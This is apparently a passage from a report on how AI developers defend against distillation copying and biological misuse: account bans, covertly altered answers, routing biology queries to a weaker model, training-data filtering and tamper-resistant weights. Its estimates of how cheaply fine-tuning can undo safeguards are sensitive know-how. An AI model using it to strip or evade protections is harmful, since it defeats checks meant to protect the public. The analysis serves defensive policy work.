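A single request rarely reveals that someone is copying a model, since a request for help with code looks much the same whoever sends it. Developers therefore look for patterns across many accounts. OpenAI says that when it confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts.

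Anthropic reports larger effects. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the company said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

A cut of that size could still leave a copier with plenty of data. Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, of which 19 million would remain after a 90 per cent cut and 1.9 million after a 99 per cent cut. The student models in the chemistry experiment learned from only thousands of examples. A copier that chose its questions well could therefore learn a good deal from 1.9 million exchanges, although long programming tasks probably require more data than chemistry questions. The real reduction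 may also be smaller than Anthropic thinks, because the company can count only the copying it detects.

Better defences at one company may send copiers to another. Unnamed sources cited by IBTimes UK said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser, and that both companies relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. Nobody has published records that would confirm this. If the sources are right, Anthropic protected Claude but did little to slow the copiers, who turned to a model whose hidden reasoning OpenAI's own test recovered 54 per cent of the time. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is now applying some of the newer protections to GPT-6 Astra as well.

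Developers have reason to share what they find, because a campaign that spreads its traffic over several companies may look like ordinary use to each. OpenAI gives other model providers the warning signs it has identified, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. The US agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September want cooperation to go further, with developers, cloud platforms and resellers comparing their records.

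SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that competing AI companies have no established way of sharing on this scale. The agencies did not say who should set one up or what legal protection participants would have. The Forum already gives some developers a channel, but resellers have less reason to help because they earn money from the traffic.

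### Altering answers to suspected copiers

The agencies also made a more contentious recommendation, that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists this among three immediate actions, alongside better detection and intelligence sharing. The aim is to let the copier keep collecting answers that are less useful as training data.

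According to SecureWorld, the developer could make the reasoning shallower, give a different but still correct line of reasoning, or change the style. The developer would not tell the account holder, because a copier that knew of the change would look for a way around it. The agencies say developers should, however, tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. Otherwise, an evaluator might unknowingly test a weakened model and report that the model is less dangerous than it is.

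The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that whenever a company wrongly suspects an ordinary customer, that customer gets worse answers "with no way to know". Such mistakes could be common even with a good detector, because honest customers greatly outnumber copiers. Suppose, with invented figures, that copiers hold 10,000 of a company's million accounts, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,000 accounts belonging to copiers and 9,900 belonging to honest customers.

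The harm to customers depends on how the answers are altered. A customer who gets a correct answer by a different route loses little. Shallower reasoning does more harm to a scientist who relies on the answer to plan an experiment, and a detector is likely to flag laboratories that send thousands of similar questions. SecureWorld adds that now that the advice is public, any heavy user may reasonably wonder about the quality of the answers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the benefit, which is how much less a student model learns from altered answers.

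### Restricting what the original will say

A developer can also limit how much biology and chemistry its model's answers contain. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request for biology that Anthropic wants to restrict, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and answers instead.

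Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It said its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. This claim is firmer than the one in its September report, but the post contains no test results. If the claim is right, an equally able copy without safeguards would give the kind of help that the developers' argument depends on.

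Anthropic wrote that it knew the block would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but that refining the classifiers first would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower version of the classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 per cent less often. Most of the improvement should be in everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic admits that Fable "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research or drug development.

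The 85 per cent is a relative reduction. If 40 in every 1,000 requests went to the weaker model before the change, 6 would do so now, but if 400 did, 60 still would. Anthropic did not publish the share of harmless requests that the classifier still blocks. Nor did it say how many harmful requests the new version misses, only that it had verified that the classifier would "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research. The figure is good evidence that the model is more convenient to use, but it can't show whether the protection has weakened.

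Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals less restricted versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The safeguards therefore hinder research less, but the vetting becomes more important, because an approved account would also be a good source of training data for someone trying to copy the models' abilities.

Sending requests to Opus 5 has a further effect that Anthropic does not discuss in the post. Someone who trains a student on Fable 5's answers gets Opus 5's answers on restricted biology, so the student learns that subject from a weaker teacher. But Opus 5 is still a strong teacher. In the chemistry experiment, permitted answers from the much older Claude 4 Opus produced the largest gain that Kaunismaa and colleagues found.

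Blocking only harmful answers does little against copying, because the permitted answers teach general scientific skills and even a perfect classifier lets them through. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of learning only by blocking harmless answers as well, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. The August revision unblocked some of those answers, though probably not the ones most useful to copiers. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that answers from subjects further from the dangerous tasks taught the student model little, and most of what Anthropic unblocked is about everyday health and education. The professional questions it still restricts are closer to weapons work and would make better training data.

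The biology classifiers do not stop someone who copies a model by asking only for help with programming. If Anthropic is right that a student model can gain biological ability from those exchanges, restricting answers about biology will not prevent it, and the company has to rely on catching whoever is copying the model.

### Building protection into the weights

None of these measures works once a developer publishes a model's weights. The protection then has to be in the weights and survive other people's attempts to change them. If it did, copies of that model would keep the protection.

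The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with about 7 billion parameters on what was left. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on such text, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens. By comparison, ordinary refusal training can fail after a few steps, and TAR, a method that trains a model to withstand later tampering, has held for hundreds of steps on a model of similar size.

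Filtering the training data lasts longer than refusal training because anyone undoing it has to teach the model the missing knowledge from scratch, rather than just train it to stop refusing.

Casper and colleagues report that the filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents. They add that developers may discover that a filter was badly designed only at the end of a long training run, which they might then have to repeat.

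Filtering works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science can give durable protection, while removing a niche topic or examples of bad behaviour does not. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' result is for biology, so a filter for chemical weapons might do better or worse.

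Training a model of this size for ten thousand steps costs a few hundred dollars at most, which would hardly deter anyone who could afford a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They measured the protection from filtering with test questions, which are only a rough guide to whether a model could help with real work.

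Retraining a larger model costs more per step but might take fewer steps, and there seem to be no published measurements of the net effect. Costs also fall over time. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. If undoing a protection costs $10,000 today, cheaper computing alone would reduce that to about $3,600 in three years. If better methods also made this kind of retraining three times as efficient each year, which is uncertain, the cost would fall to about $135.

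Tamper resistance mainly delays the removal of safeguards. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome enough. Steph Guerra of RAND thinks it is unclear whether truly tamper-resistant safeguards will ever exist.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first giving people limited access through its own servers and publishing the weights later. Casper and colleagues list this among the methods that need more research. Users have to wait longer for the weights, but the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change the safeguards or cancel the release.

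These methods can protect a developer's own open-weight model but not a student that a rival trains. Tamper-resistant training changes how one set of weights responds to further training. The student has different weights, and training on the teacher's answers would not give them the same resistance.

Filtering a teacher model's training data protects against misuse of a student model only by keeping the removed facts out of the teacher's answers. The student may still have those facts if its own developer trained it on unfiltered text, and copying the teacher would then teach it how to reason about them. Filtering a closed model's training data would probably reduce what a copier could gain, but the companies with the best closed models also want to sell them to biologists, who need much of the same knowledge.

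A filtered open-weight model can also be trained on another model's outputs. O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs against retraining on 300 million tokens. Lambert estimates that the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained at least 150 billion tokens, or at least 500 times as many. Most of those tokens had nothing to do with biology, but a company that trains models on this scale could do far more retraining than the experiment covered.

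### Protections outside the model

Protections that do not depend on any model, such as the screening of DNA orders, make it less likely that someone can act on help they got from a model. They do not affect any of the four premises of the developers' argument.

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy for preventing a large-scale biological attack. It contains nine measures, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, and Guerra, the strategy's lead author, groups them into four lines of defence. A model without safeguards would weaken some of these much more than others.

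| RAND's line of defence | Examples | What an unprotected copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to information | Model safeguards, vetted access | The copy's users avoid the original's safeguards |
| Controlling access to materials | Screening of DNA and RNA orders | Nothing directly |
| Detecting misuse early | Real-time monitoring | The developer cannot see what people do with the copy |
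| Responding quickly and identifying the attacker | Public-health preparedness, attribution | Nothing directly |

Screening means that a company making DNA to order checks whether the requested sequence is dangerous. To do this, the company needs to know what to look for. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. Efforts to extend the lists have begun, but CSIS thinks they could quickly fall behind because data collection is slow and uneven. A more capable model, original or copied, might worsen this problem by helping someone design a sequence that is not on any list. DNA screening does not address chemical weapons, which require controls on different materials.

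Good screening would reduce the harm from copying but not eliminate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 people a year could get as far as placing a dangerous order, and that screening stops 90 per cent of them, so one succeeds. If unprotected copies doubled the number of people to 20, two would succeed. Copying would still double the number of successful orders, but it would add one a year instead of the ten it would add without screening.

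RAND also recommends protecting some biological data and software. Guerra told Axios that pharmaceutical companies already keep much of theirs private, and that she is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities. She proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets that are easiest to misuse. Unlike a filter on one company's training data, this would limit what every developer's model could learn, including models made by copying another. It would also make science less open, since researchers who now download data freely would have to apply for some of it. Data that is already public would remain in circulation.

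Dettman, Lathrop and other RAND researchers had made a similar attempt to set priorities in January, in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026). They grouped proposals from many earlier reports by the step in creating a biological threat that each would interrupt. They found that researchers had done a great deal to evaluate the risk from AI but had developed few practical measures to reduce it.

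The right mix of defenses depends on the attacker. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program". Such a state could presumably make its own DNA, so screening commercial orders would not do much either. Guerra thinks the ability to detect attacks early and identify who was responsible might deter them.
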